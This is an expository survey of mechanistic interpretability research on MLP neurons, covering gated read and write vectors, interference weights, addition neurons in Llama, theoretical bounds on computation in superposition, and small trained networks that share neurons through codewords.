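Reversing both the up vector and the write vector leaves a neuron's behaviour unchanged, so the sign of the comparison with the gate vector has no meaning by itself. The neuron that strengthens or weakens *review* when a verb should come next is an example of conditional enrichment. A proportional-change neuron might detect *review* with its gate and add or subtract that word depending on how strongly the stream indicates that a verb comes next.

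In Llama-3.2-3B, about a quarter of all neurons write along at least one of their read vectors, rising to half in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these are conditional enrichment neurons. Across all 12 gated models in the study, the median cosine between up and write vectors is generally positive in the early-middle layers and negative at the end. Perhaps earlier layers add related information to concepts already in the stream and the last layers remove what the next prediction doesn't need, but Gerstner and Schütze had not tested this by removing neurons.

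Enrichment is rarely pure amplification, because the cosines are usually clearly below 1. A neuron can therefore detect *Ireland* and write something closer to *Dublin*. The two read vectors tend to be almost orthogonal, but both may still detect the same concept. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal, but each has a cosine of 0.7 with (1, 1). A neuron with these read vectors has a large positive activation only if both readings are positive, so it is more selective than a neuron whose two read vectors are identical.

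Weights alone can still mislead about what a neuron does. Neuron 9634 in the last layer of OLMo-7B has a write vector close to the direction for *again*, while both its read vectors point roughly the opposite way. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, ran the model on 20 million tokens and found that 67.7% of the neuron's activations combined a positive gate reading with a negative up reading. In those cases the neuron subtracts *again*, and in the strongest examples the next word is often a different adverb, such as *meanwhile* or *instead*. From the weights alone, one would expect the activation to be mostly positive, because similar read vectors should give readings with the same sign.

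Both readings were negative on another 17.3% of tokens, so the stream already pointed towards *again*, and a ReLU gate would have shut the neuron off. But Swish is slightly negative for negative inputs, so multiplying its output by the other negative reading gave a positive number, and the neuron added a little more of *again*. The strongest cases included the word *once*, which "again" naturally follows. Although the neuron's weights put it in the depletion class, it strengthens *again* in its most interpretable contexts.

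### Interference weights

The overlap between write vectors and later read vectors also creates connections between neurons. If an earlier neuron has write vector w_i and a later one has read vector r_j, the direct connection between them has strength r_j · w_i. This product is called a virtual weight because the model never stores it as a separate number. With so many vectors in one stream, almost every such pair of neurons has a nonzero virtual weight, whether or not the connection is useful. The same is true of connections between features.

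*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) illustrates this with the toy autoencoder that stores features in superposition. Ideally, each feature would have a virtual weight of 1 to itself and 0 to every other feature, but in the pentagon each feature also has a weight of 0.31 to both of its neighbours. Interference weights are weights like these, which result from representing features in too few dimensions.

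Olah and colleagues consider two definitions of interference weights. One is the difference between the actual weights and the ideal ones, and the other is any weight whose removal would not increase the model's loss. When they trained a toy model twice from different random seeds, the useful weights were large in both versions, while the interference weights were unrelated between versions. But on a more complicated task, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding all the small weights would remove some useful connections and keep some useless ones.

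The same thing happens in a trained language model. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* studies a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. It replaces the MLP with a transcoder and multiplies out the paths between tokens, positions, latents and outputs, which gives about 331 million virtual weights. The output token with the largest direct weight from the token "IN" is "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. On real text, other paths outweigh this connection, and its influence on the output is about a thousandth that of the strongest connections from "IN".

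The researchers measured each weight's *effectiveness*, which is how much it changes the output probabilities, and its *helpfulness*, which is how much the loss rises without it. Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. Pruning the least effective 70% of weights raised the loss by 0.01 nats, and pruning 85% raised it by 0.1. But pruning by effectiveness did not completely isolate the helpful weights, and the remaining weights still outnumbered the original model's parameters.

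This is a serious problem for vocabulary projection. One transcoder latent in the model responds mainly to the ends of words in French and other European languages, but its largest output weights point to tokens in Arabic script. These weights are ineffective or harmful, so the top tokens are misleading. Another latent responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights do point to the right tokens. It would be hard to tell from the weights alone which latent's top tokens to trust.

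Interference weights are still part of the computation, and an unusual input could make one matter if the competing paths were absent. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that these weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. They think alignment research can probably ignore interference weights for the most part, but they are not fully convinced.

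### The 28 addition neurons

One way around these problems is to find out what a layer's total output does, then work back to the neurons. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) did this for addition in Llama-3.1-8B, using plain sums and questions such as which month comes six months after August.

They first looked for a small subspace of the residual stream that holds the answer. Their method copies the part of the stream inside a candidate subspace from one prompt to another, and adjusts the subspace until the model gives the first prompt's answer. This worked almost perfectly just after layer 18. Patching from a question asking which month is six months after August into an ordinary addition problem made the model answer 14, or sometimes 114, but never a month. The model apparently treats August as 8, adds 6, and converts 14 to February in later layers. Projecting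 the layer-18 write vectors onto the vocabulary would not reveal that conversion.

For addition, the subspace had 16 dimensions. Feucht and colleagues measured what fraction of each write vector's length lay inside it. A random vector in a stream of 4,096 dimensions would score about √(16/4096), or 0.06, but 28 of the layer's 14,336 neurons scored above 0.4. Setting these neurons' activations to zero cut the model's accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. When they instead removed all the other neurons in the layer, accuracy fell only to 86%. Most of the new errors involved two large numbers, so the 0.4 threshold probably missed some neurons.

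The neurons represent a sum as angles on several circles. On a circle with period T, the number n is at an angle of 360° × n/T. For "four hours after 18:00", the sum is 22, which is at 72° on the circle with period 10 and at 144° on the one with period 5. The 28 neurons form clusters with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and write vectors from different clusters are orthogonal. Within a cluster, each neuron's write vector is a fixed arrow in the plane of the circle, and the neuron's activation stretches, shrinks or reverses it. A single arrow may not point towards the right answer, but the sum of the arrows does.

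Gating helps explain how a neuron can combine two numbers. On the calendar and clock questions, about 17 of the 28 neurons read one number with the gate vector and the other with the up vector. In one period-5 neuron, the gate reading is high when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the up reading responds when the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of five. The neuron's activation is the product of the two signals. On plain sums, by contrast, both vectors in every neuron respond to both numbers.

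The two neurons with period 2 show why a write vector is hard to interpret alone. One is active when an even and an odd number give an odd sum, and the other when two even numbers give an even sum. Their write vectors are almost identical inside the answer subspace, with a cosine of 0.997. But the second neuron's activation is always negative, so the two push the stream in opposite directions. Removing both neurons moved probability from the correct answer to neighbouring numbers of the wrong parity.

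These results come from one model and a task with an unusually regular structure, and the number of neurons depends on the method used to find them. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) ranked neurons in three other Llama-3 models by their effect on the answer instead of by their write vectors. The neurons selected for symbolic sums, word problems and Python code overlapped most when they kept the top 50 to 100 in each layer from the middle of the model onwards. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful attempt into the failed one fixed more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction.

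## How a layer can compute more functions than it has neurons

The 28 addition neurons in Llama all contribute to one calculation. At least in theory, one neuron can also contribute to thousands of separate calculations. A layer can then compute many more nonlinear functions than it has neurons. Researchers call this computation in superposition.

Computing more functions than a layer has neurons is harder than storing features in superposition. The toy autoencoder that keeps five features in two dimensions only has to return those same features, and it has a separate ReLU at the output to reduce the interference in each one. An MLP layer has to produce features that its input did not contain, with fewer ReLUs than new features.

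The standard test case is computing the AND of every pair of input features. Suppose there are m features, each either 0 or 1, and at most s of them are 1 at the same time, with s much smaller than m. For m = 1,000 there are 499,500 pairs. A single ReLU neuron can compute an AND, so a layer with one neuron per pair could compute them all. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) showed that far fewer neurons are enough when m is large.

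### Reading an AND from shared neurons

In their construction, every neuron reads a random subset of the features, each with weight 1, and has a bias of −1. If c of the features in its subset are active, its activation is

a = max(0, c − 1)

The neuron therefore outputs 0 when at most one of its features is active, 1 when two are active, and 2 when three are. To read the AND of two features, one averages the activations of all the neurons that take both as inputs.

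Suppose there are 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, and each neuron reads each feature with 5% probability. A neuron then reads about 50 features, and any two features share about 25 neurons (10,000 × 0.05²). Now suppose only features A, B and C are active.

For the pair A and B, all 25 shared neurons have an activation of at least 1, and the few that also read C have an activation of 2, so the average is about 1.05. For A and an inactive feature D, a shared neuron is active only if it also reads B or C, and the average is about 0.10. For two inactive features, a shared neuron is active only if it reads at least two of A, B and C, and the average is about 0.007. A threshold of one half easily separates the pair whose AND is true from the pairs whose AND is false.

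The AND of A and B exists only as an average over 25 neurons, and no single neuron in this layer computes any of the required ANDs. Each neuron takes part in about 1,250 pairs and becomes active for any of them, so it would look highly polysemantic.

The scheme depends on sparsity. With 30 active features instead of three, a pair with only one active member would have an average reading of about 1.45, well over the threshold. It also depends on luck, because the number of neurons a pair shares varies. Among half a million pairs, a few will share only five or six, and one or two stray activations could spoil their average. The proof avoids this by making the overlaps larger. For a layer of d neurons, it sets the probability to log² m/√d, so each pair shares about log⁴ m neurons and the error on every pair stays below roughly log⁴ m/√d. For a fixed error ε and a fixed s, the required width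 is about log⁸ m/ε², which grows much more slowly than the number of pairs.

Hänni and colleagues count a feature as computed only if some weighted sum of the activations is within ε of the feature's correct value on every allowed input. Many papers use a weaker condition, that a plane separates the inputs that have the feature from those that don't. This is a problem because the two groups can lie arbitrarily close to the plane. Hänni and colleagues give an example of two features that meet the weaker condition, but no single MLP layer, however wide, can make their AND separable.

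They also prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights already computes all the ANDs in this sense. To read the AND of two features, one adds the activations of the neurons where the two features' weights have the same sign and subtracts the activations of the rest. When both features are active, they push each same-sign neuron in the same direction, up or down, so the inputs to those neurons vary more widely, and a ReLU turns wider variation into a higher average output. When either feature is inactive, the two groups have the same average activation, so they cancel.

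A linear probe can therefore find an AND that the model never uses. Hänni and colleagues suggest this could explain why probes can detect the exclusive-or of arbitrary pairs of concepts in language models, and they recommend similar caution about SAE latents.

### Error correction between layers

In a language model, the inputs to an MLP are in superposition, so in d dimensions a reading is typically off by about 1/√d. Hänni and colleagues' theorem for a single layer with such inputs requires √m neurons, up to powers of log m. But the computed ANDs also contain errors, which can grow exponentially with depth if the next layer uses the ANDs as inputs.

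The remedy is to follow each layer of gates with an error-correction layer, which computes no new features. This layer assigns each feature to a random set of about √d of its d neurons, with a random sign for each neuron in the set. It reads every feature from the noisy input and adds the reading, with the assigned sign, to each of that feature's neurons. Without noise, each neuron's total would be a small whole number, because each active feature contributes 1 or −1 and each inactive one contributes 0. The layer rounds the total to the nearest whole number, using a staircase function built from a few ReLUs. If the noise on a neuron is below one third, rounding removes it completely.

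The m^(2/3) in the paper's headline result comes from this step. Each neuron serves about m/√d features. Nearly all of them are inactive, but the layer reads them anyway, and each reading brings in an error of about 1/√d. Because the signs are random, the total error grows with the square root of the number of readings:

√(m/√d) × 1/√d = √m / d^(3/4)

This has to stay well below one third. So d^(3/4) must be larger than √m, which means that d must be larger than m^(2/3). (The paper's abstract attaches this figure to a single layer, where its own theorem asks for less.)

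With error correction, a network about m^(2/3) neurons wide can imitate a circuit that has m two-input gates in each layer. It needs two layers for each layer of the circuit, and the circuit can be very deep. This is guaranteed to work on all but a negligible fraction of the inputs for which the circuit stays sparse at every step.

Hänni and colleagues cite what they describe as weak evidence of something similar in a real model. In experiments on GPT-2 small, moving an activation vector a short distance hardly changed the model's output, as one would expect if later layers corrected small errors.

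### A limit on the number of functions

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that no construction can reduce the number of neurons below a certain minimum. The main step in their proof is a counting argument.

Choose m′ pairs of features and ask a network to output their ANDs in a given order. There are m′! possible orders, and each is a different task. If the network's weights take up B bits in total, then changing the weights can produce at most 2^B different functions. An architecture that can handle every order therefore needs at least log₂(m′!) bits, which is roughly m′ log m′. At a fixed number of bits per weight, it needs on the order of m′ log m′ parameters. And if it consists of a fixed number of n × n matrices, it needs

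n ≥ constant × √(m′ log m′)

A set of n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features, but the number of features it can represent may grow exponentially with n.

The bound holds even if the network gets nearly half of its test inputs wrong. When m′ is a small share of all possible pairs, the correct outputs are all 0 for most inputs with two active features, so a network that always output 0 would pass a test that drew on all such inputs. Adler and Shavit therefore test only inputs that activate one of the chosen pairs.

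Adler and Shavit also describe a network that needs on the order of √m′ log m′ neurons, close to the lower bound. For most features, it assigns random sets of neurons to the ANDs instead of to the inputs. Each AND's set is called its output channel, and the network routes both inputs to it. A later step averages over the channel, re-encodes the result and removes the remaining noise with a threshold. The result is exact, so errors don't accumulate when such networks are chained. A feature used in very many ANDs would reach too many of the layer's neurons this way, so the network handles such features separately, with random codes assigned to the inputs, as in Hänni and colleagues' construction. Adler and colleagues later found output channels in small trained networks.

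This again depends on sparsity. If v features can be active at once, the required width grows by a factor of about v2^v log m. Going from two active features to ten multiplies the v2^v part by 1,280.

### One hundred neurons or seven hundred

The two results seem to contradict each other, because Hänni and colleagues' construction appears to use far fewer neurons than a proven lower bound allows. For m = 1,000, their m^(2/3) is 100. But there are m′ = 499,500 pairs, so √m′ is about 707, or about 2,560 with the logarithm included.

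Part of the conflict comes from using m for two different things. In the stacked construction, each layer passes on m features, so a layer that passes on 1,000 features has m′ = 1,000. The lower bound is then √(1,000 × 6.9), or about 83 neurons, which is below the construction's 100. If the layer had to pass on all 499,500 ANDs, m would also be 499,500 in the construction's formula, which would give about 6,300 neurons, above the lower bound of 2,560.

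A single layer does beat the bound, however, as Adler and Shavit note about an earlier version of the construction. This is possible because an AND counts as computed if a suitable weighted sum of the neurons' outputs would recover it, even though the layer never outputs it explicitly. Recovering all 499,500 ANDs from 100 neurons would take 499,500 readout vectors, or nearly 50 million numbers, which the neuron count leaves out. Specifying the order of 499,500 outputs takes about 8.7 million bits. The readout vectors can easily hold that much information, but a 100 × 100 matrix, with its 10,000 entries, cannot.

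The lower bound also assumes an architecture that can perform any task in a family, given the right weights. It implies that most of those tasks need long descriptions, though a particular task can still have a short one. "Compute every pair" is an extreme case. If the order of the outputs doesn't matter, there is only one such task, so the count gives a lower bound of zero bits. Adler and Shavit have a bound for unordered outputs that allows for errors, but it covers only tasks that use at most half of the possible pairs.

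Finally, neither formula predicts an actual number of neurons, because both leave out constants and Hänni and colleagues' also leaves out powers of log m. These omitted factors are large at m = 1,000. With 100 neurons and natural logarithms, the probability log² m/√d is 4.8, and a probability can't exceed 1, so the layer can't be built as described. The guaranteed width of log⁸ m/ε² is more than 5 million neurons, ten times as many as the plain method with one neuron per pair. The example with 10,000 neurons works for typical pairs, but the proof doesn't cover it. These theorems describe how the number of neurons needed grows when m is very large, and they don't guarantee any saving for 1,000 features.

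### From single gates to whole circuits

ANDs are enough to build any other logical function. If x and y are 0 or 1, their AND is the product xy, and

x OR y = x + y − xy

x XOR y = x + y − 2xy

More generally, the output of a circuit with L layers of two-input gates is a weighted sum of ANDs, each of at most 2^L features. A neuron with bias −(n − 1) can detect when n features are active at once, so the random-subset construction also works for larger ANDs. Hänni and colleagues conclude that a single MLP layer can make the outputs of many small circuits readable together. The resources needed grow exponentially with the circuits' depth, so deeper circuits need the alternating layers of gates and error correction.

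The circuits can also compute non-logical functions. Suppose we have T small MLPs, each q neurons wide, and want to run all of them inside one network n neurons wide, where n is much smaller than Tq. Suppose also that only a few of the small networks are active on any input. We can copy each neuron of a small network onto several neurons of the large one and read it by averaging the copies. If no two small networks share more than one copy of any neuron, an active network can disturb only a small part of the average for any neuron in another.

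Together, the T small networks have Tq² weights per layer, and the large network has n² weights per layer in which to store them. If the weights in both have similar precision, T can be at most about n²/q². For n = 10,000 and q = 10, the limit is a million small networks, with ten million neurons per layer in total. The noise lowers this limit, and lowers it more when more small networks are active at once.

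Most of the noise in a deep network of this kind comes from the small networks that are inactive. An inactive network's activations are zero, but its weights are still part of the large matrix. Stray activity on its neurons passes through those weights and reaches neurons that an active network is using. With a million inactive networks, this noise would soon overwhelm the signal, so each of them has to suppress small inputs. The effect first appears in the second layer, so an experiment with a single layer cannot reveal it.

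### A tiny average error and failure on most inputs

All these results need a definition of success, and the choice of definition makes a large difference. *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) works out this difference for a d-dimensional vector that stores m features in random directions, with a random k of them active. Each pair of features has its own threshold unit, which computes their AND by reading the vector along the sum of their directions. The reading is near 2 if both features are active, near 1 if one is and near 0 if neither is, so the threshold belongs between 1 and 2. Because each AND has its own unit, this theory concerns the width of the stored vector, not the number of neurons that compute on it.

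In one of their simulations, a vector of roughly 270,000 dimensions represented about 1.1 trillion features, of which 1,024 were active. At least one output was wrong in 85% of random draws, but the expected number of wrong outputs was only 427 out of about 6 × 10²³, an error rate of 7.1 × 10⁻²². When they made the vector 40% narrower, every draw contained an error, but the error rate was still only 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁸.

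The average is so low because almost every pair consists of two inactive features, and those cases are easy. In a smaller example with 1,000 features, three of them active, only three of the 499,500 ANDs are true. A layer that always outputs 0 would therefore be right 99.9994% of the time without computing any of them.

The average number of errors can also overstate the errors in a typical draw, because errors come in clusters. If the vector gives an inactive feature an unusually high reading, that feature produces false ANDs with many of its active partners at once. In a simulation with a far larger set of features, all 4,096 draws were free of errors, yet the expected number of errors per draw was 2.8 × 10¹⁹. Almost all of that expectation came from draws with huge numbers of errors, which were too rare to appear in the sample.

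Li and colleagues derive the width that each standard of success requires when m is very large compared with k:

| Standard of success | Width of the stored vector |
|---|---|
| The fraction of wrong outputs approaches zero | Anything that grows faster than k |
| All outputs are correct on a typical input | 2k log m |
| The expected number of wrong outputs approaches zero | 4k log m |
| All outputs are correct on every possible input | On the order of k² log m |

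The two middle rows assume the best threshold, which is somewhat above 1.5 because, with so many inactive features, some will have unusually high readings. A threshold of 1.5, halfway between the readings it has to separate, would make the values in both rows four times as large. The last row uses a threshold of 1.5. It is much more demanding because someone who knows the feature directions can pick active features that all lean towards the same pair. Their interference then grows in proportion to k, while random interference grows only with √k.

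A loss averaged over all outputs tests only the standard in the first row. Li and colleagues therefore argue that anyone who says a layer computes in superposition should state which standard the layer meets. The difference matters especially for safety, because a layer can meet the first three standards and still fail on inputs an adversary has chosen.

### What the theory assumes about real models

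Both constructions assume that features are either on or off, but many features in a language model probably vary in strength. They also require that only a few features be active at a time, and it is an open question, according to Hänni and colleagues, whether even a significant fraction of real features are sparse. Hänni and colleagues also say that their whole way of looking at the problem "could turn out to be thoroughly confused".

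Another common assumption is that the directions are random, and there is some evidence against it. In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) examined 24 published SAE dictionaries and 16 MLP output matrices. For each, they calculated how much the directions interfere under the best possible linear readout and compared this with the minimum for that number of directions and dimensions. Random directions came within 0.05% of the minimum, while all 40 trained sets were 0.5% to 20% above it. In the trained sets, it also took 4 to 40 fewer simultaneously active features to reach the point where some feature has no linear rule that is sure to recover it.

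SAEs trained in the same way on a randomly initialised model came within 0.7% of the minimum, so most of the excess seems to reflect what the original model had learned. Calculations based on random directions may therefore underestimate the noise in a trained model. But the measure weights all overlaps equally, and training may have put the overlaps between features that rarely occur together, where they add the least noise.

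The theorems show that a layer could compute many more functions than it has neurons, but they don't show that training finds the weights to do so, and this is the largest gap. The result about random weights suggests that training wouldn't have to start far from such a solution, but experiments have to test whether it gets there. The small network in *Compressed Computation* (2025), for example, trained on the ANDs of all pairs of inputs but did not come close to the theoretical limits, in part because its design restricted only the number of neurons and left it with plenty of parameters.

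## Small trained networks that share neurons, taken apart

Training can produce circuits that share neurons, at least in small networks. In an early example from 2022, Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compute the absolute value of each input. A ReLU layer can do this by adding ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), which takes two neurons per input. A network with three inputs and six neurons learned this arrangement. They then trained networks with 100 inputs of decreasing importance and only 40 neurons. As in the toy autoencoder, sharing began when the inputs became rare, and at intermediate sparsity the most important inputs still tended to have their own neurons.

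Many neurons had one large input weight and a few smaller ones. Nearly all of such a neuron's strongest activations come from one input, and the weaker ones come from a mixture. The same group saw this pattern in the neurons of real language models.

Elhage and colleagues also worked out how some of the sharing operates. In their illustration, a neuron reads two inputs with unequal weights and writes to the two outputs with the reciprocal weights:

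h = ReLU(2x_1 − ½x_2)

contribution to y_1 = ½h, contribution to y_2 = 2h

If x_2 = −1 and x_1 = 0, then h is ½. The neuron adds 1 to y_2, which is correct, and only ¼ to y_1. If x_1 = 1 and x_2 = 0, then h is 2, and the neuron adds the correct 1 to y_1 but also adds 4 to y_2, which should be 0. Nearly all the interference is therefore from x_1 to y_2, and a second neuron that is active when x_1 is positive can remove it. This neuron subtracts enough from y_2 to make the total negative, and a ReLU on the output turns that into 0.

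This demonstration is weaker than it seems because the network had a ReLU on each of its 100 outputs, so the 40 hidden neurons were not its only nonlinearities. Elhage and colleagues also couldn't use the loss to measure how much the network gained by sharing neurons, because making the inputs sparser changes the task.

### One hundred ReLUs from fifty neurons

Braun and colleagues (2025) proposed a task without these problems, called compressed computation. A layer of 50 ReLU neurons has to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, and its outputs are linear. Each input is usually 0 and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. A network that doesn't share neurons can use each neuron to compute one ReLU and ignore the other 50 inputs. An active input is positive half the time, and its average squared value is then ⅓, so ignoring it gives a mean squared error of ⅙. Only half the inputs are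 ignored, so the average over all 100 is 0.083. Their network had a lower loss than this when the inputs were sparse, so it seemed to compute more ReLUs than it had neurons.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the design. The network first placed its inputs along fixed random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions. A residual connection carried them to the output, where the target was x + ReLU(x). Random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.03, so the residual connection also carried a little of each input to every other input's output. The neurons had to correct for this, which made their real target

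y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where M contains the unwanted overlaps with their signs reversed.

Bhagat and colleagues then trained a plain layer on this target with different versions of M. With M set to zero, the network no longer beat the simple solution on sparse inputs. The network's advantage grew with the size of M's entries up to about 0.03 and shrank beyond that. When they trained a network with mixing and then continued training without it, the loss went straight back to that of the simple solution.

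A geometric argument explains much of why contaminating a target makes it easier to fit. The layer's output is a weighted sum of 50 write vectors, so it lies in a subspace of at most 50 dimensions. If one positive input is active at a time, the targets lie along 100 perpendicular axes, and a 50-dimensional subspace captures exactly half of their total squared length. At least half of the squared error therefore remains whatever the neurons do, and ignoring 50 inputs already achieves this minimum. The minimum is less than 1% lower if each input is active 2% of the time, so no arrangement of shared neurons could have done much better than ignoring 50 inputs under squared error.

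Mixing changes the minimum because it stretches the target along some directions and shrinks it along others. A layer that covers the 50 most stretched directions leaves less error. This fits Bhagat and colleagues' finding that the neurons' read and write vectors lay mostly in the space spanned by the top 50 eigenvectors of M. However, Bhagat and colleagues did not fully reverse-engineer the network. Weights they built from M alone beat the simple solution but not the trained network.

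### Changing the loss

Stefan Heimersheim, an author of both of those papers, tried again with a different loss in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026). He and Ferreira da Silva removed the residual connection and the random directions, leaving 100 inputs, 50 ReLU neurons without biases, and 100 linear outputs. Each input was active 2% of the time, so two were active at once on average.

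Under squared error, the network still computed only half of the ReLUs. The researchers then trained it to minimise the average fourth power of the error. An error of 1 on one output has the same total squared error as errors of ½ on four outputs, but four times the total fourth-power error. The new loss therefore penalises a few large errors more than many small ones.

The resulting network computed all 100 ReLUs about equally well. For each feature, the researchers measured the average squared error, then divided the standard deviation of these errors by their mean. This ratio is 1 if half the features have no error and the other half have equal errors. It was 0.999 with the squared-error loss and 0.031 with the fourth-power loss. Every other exponent they tried above 2, from 2.5 to 8, also gave a ratio below 0.05.

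### Finding the code

The network's input weights fall into two clearly separate groups, one around 0.34 and the other around −0.02. Each feature has large weights to 5 to 7 neurons, a set that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call the feature's codeword. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. Two random sets of this size would share 0.6 neurons on average, so most pairs of features share few neurons or none.

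Suppose feature A has a value of 0.5 and all the others are 0. Each neuron in A's codeword has an activation of about 0.17. The remaining neurons receive small negative inputs, which the ReLU sets to zero. The output weights for A then add up the activations in its codeword. If A is −0.5, its neurons are inactive and its output is close to 0, as it should be. Errors come mainly from overlaps between codewords. If A is 0.5, B is −0.5 and their codewords share a neuron, the two inputs roughly cancel there, and the output for A is too low.

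To test whether the codeword identifies the feature, the researchers took the activations that one feature produced and moved them to the neurons of another feature's codeword, for every pair of features with codewords of the same length. The second feature had the largest output every time. The output weights evidently depend on which neurons are active, and the small differences in how strongly they are active don't change which feature has the largest output.

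The trained output weights also have a simple form, close to a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights (cosine similarity 0.996). The input weights map 100 numbers to 50, so they have no exact inverse, and the pseudoinverse is the closest linear substitute. Because the codewords overlap so little, applying the pseudoinverse is close to reading each feature from the same neurons that encode it.

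The network systematically underestimates its outputs. When one feature is active and positive, its output is only about 0.81 of the correct value. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim attribute this to interference, since smaller outputs also reduce the false signals on the many inactive features. The remaining false signals still add up. With 50 neurons and an average output of 0.81, the total squared error on single positive inputs must be at least 38% higher than that of a network that ignores half the features. Sharing neurons is better here only under a measure that penalizes large errors more heavily than squared error does.

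### Three numbers and what they leave out

Given the codewords, three numbers describe the network fairly well: the weight from a feature to the neurons in its codeword, the weight to all other neurons, and the scale of the pseudoinverse. A network built from the codewords and these three numbers has 1.13 times the trained network's fourth-power loss. A network that ignores half the features has about 28 times the trained network's loss, or 26 times if it outputs a constant for the ignored features.

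The researchers also replaced parts of this description to see where the remaining loss came from:

| Input weights | Output weights | Loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Random codewords, two values | Scaled pseudoinverse | 1.90 |
| Regular codewords with little overlap, two values | Scaled pseudoinverse | 1.12 |
| Trained codewords, two values | Scaled pseudoinverse | 1.13 |
| Trained codewords, two values | Trained | 1.06 |
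| Trained codewords, each weight fitted separately | Scaled pseudoinverse | 1.05 |

The regular codewords assign five neurons to each feature and the same number of features to each neuron. They work as well as the trained codewords, so which neurons each feature uses hardly matters as long as the overlaps are small.

The individual weights do matter, but they are only partly understood. Neurons that belong to more codewords have smaller input weights, which accounts for about 67% of the variation. But when every neuron belongs to the same number of codewords, the best weights vary almost as much. The small difference between the output weights and the pseudoinverse is also unexplained.

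Every input and output of this network had a label before training began. Input 37 is feature 37, and output 37 should be its ReLU, so there was nothing for an SAE to decode at either end. The researchers still had to look at the weights to find the codewords. The same labels apply to the network trained with squared error, which has no codewords of this kind.

The result seems to hold beyond this one network, with some limits. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found similarly even errors with 1,000 features and 500 neurons, though they didn't check that larger network for codewords. Borobia and colleagues trained networks with 50 to 400 neurons and twice as many features. They calculated how many features could be active at once while every feature still had a linear rule that was sure to recover it. Under squared error, at least one feature had no such rule with just two active. Under the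 fourth-power loss, every feature had one with up to four active at 50 neurons and up to ten at 400. Random, untrained input weights allowed three and eight. The measure behind these counts was 42% higher for trained than for untrained weights at 50 neurons but only 18% higher at 400. The smaller difference may be due to a real ceiling or to too little training of the larger networks.

### Codes in other tasks

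At about the same time, Gibson trained a network that learned a similar code for a different purpose (*Neural networks learn bloom filters*, 2026). Its input is a weighted sum of vectors for a few tokens from a large vocabulary. The network has to assign equal probability to those tokens, whatever their weights, and zero to all others.

A Bloom filter is a data structure that records which items are in a set. It assigns each item a few positions in a list of bits and switches those positions on when the item is added. An item counts as present if all its positions are on. The filter therefore never misses an item that is present, but it occasionally accepts an absent item because other items have switched on all its positions.

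Gibson's network gives each token a sparse set of neurons that works much like such a set of positions. The signal at each position initially depends on the tokens' weights and on how many tokens share that position. The MLP reduces the larger signals, so all the positions in use end up with roughly the same value. The large positive input weights and the negative output weights occur in exactly matching places, as this mechanism requires. When the active tokens covered all of another token's positions, the network gave that token about the same probability as the correct ones, but it gave the token much less if one position was missing.

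On any one input, it helps this network when the active tokens share positions, because they then cover fewer positions in total and are less likely to cover an absent token's set of positions. In the fourth-power network, by contrast, overlap between active features causes errors. Gibson could explain why false positives are rare but not why the correct tokens have nearly equal probabilities.

Both of these networks assign a code to each input. A network that combines its inputs can instead assign a code to each result, as Adler and Shavit's construction does with its output channels. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) calls this feature channel coding. For example, a layer can compute x_3 AND x_6 by connecting both inputs to neurons 4 and 10, each of which computes the AND. Neuron 4 might also belong to the channel for x_2 AND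 x_4. If x_2 and x_3 are active together, neuron 4 gives a false signal, but neuron 10 stays inactive, so a later layer can still tell that x_3 AND x_6 is false.

Adler and colleagues trained small networks on logical formulas and looked for such channels using only the signs of the weights. They found matching patterns much more often than expected by chance, and for some networks they recovered the whole computation without running the network or training an SAE. The patterns emerged gradually during training. As the formulas grew longer, the networks no longer had room for separate channels and their accuracy fell sharply, and they seemed to have no other method.

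Training doesn't always lead to sparse codes, however. Newgas's network in *Compressed Computation*, which computes the AND of every pair of 100 inputs, uses every neuron for every output. (Despite the title, this is not Braun and colleagues' task.) Each input weight takes one of two values, typically around 0.1 and −0.25, with no apparent pattern. For any two inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups: those with the positive weight for both inputs (A), for only the first (B1), for only the second (B2), and for neither (C). With a bias of 0.05 and no other active inputs, the activations are:

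| Active inputs | A | B1 | B2 | C | 4(A + C − B1 − B2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is the AND. Other active inputs add noise, which the output weights reduce by averaging over many neurons. The network used this circuit even when it had enough neurons to give each of the 4,950 pairs its own. Its output weights were unrestricted, so it could spread each function over the whole layer with little penalty. This network has no small codewords, although it shares neurons even more heavily than the others.

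### How much carries over to language models

These networks are much simpler than a layer of a language model. Their features are independent, researchers chose the functions in advance, and most have only one hidden layer. Language models also don't train on the fourth power of an error. Gibson says there is no evidence that language models use Bloom filters.

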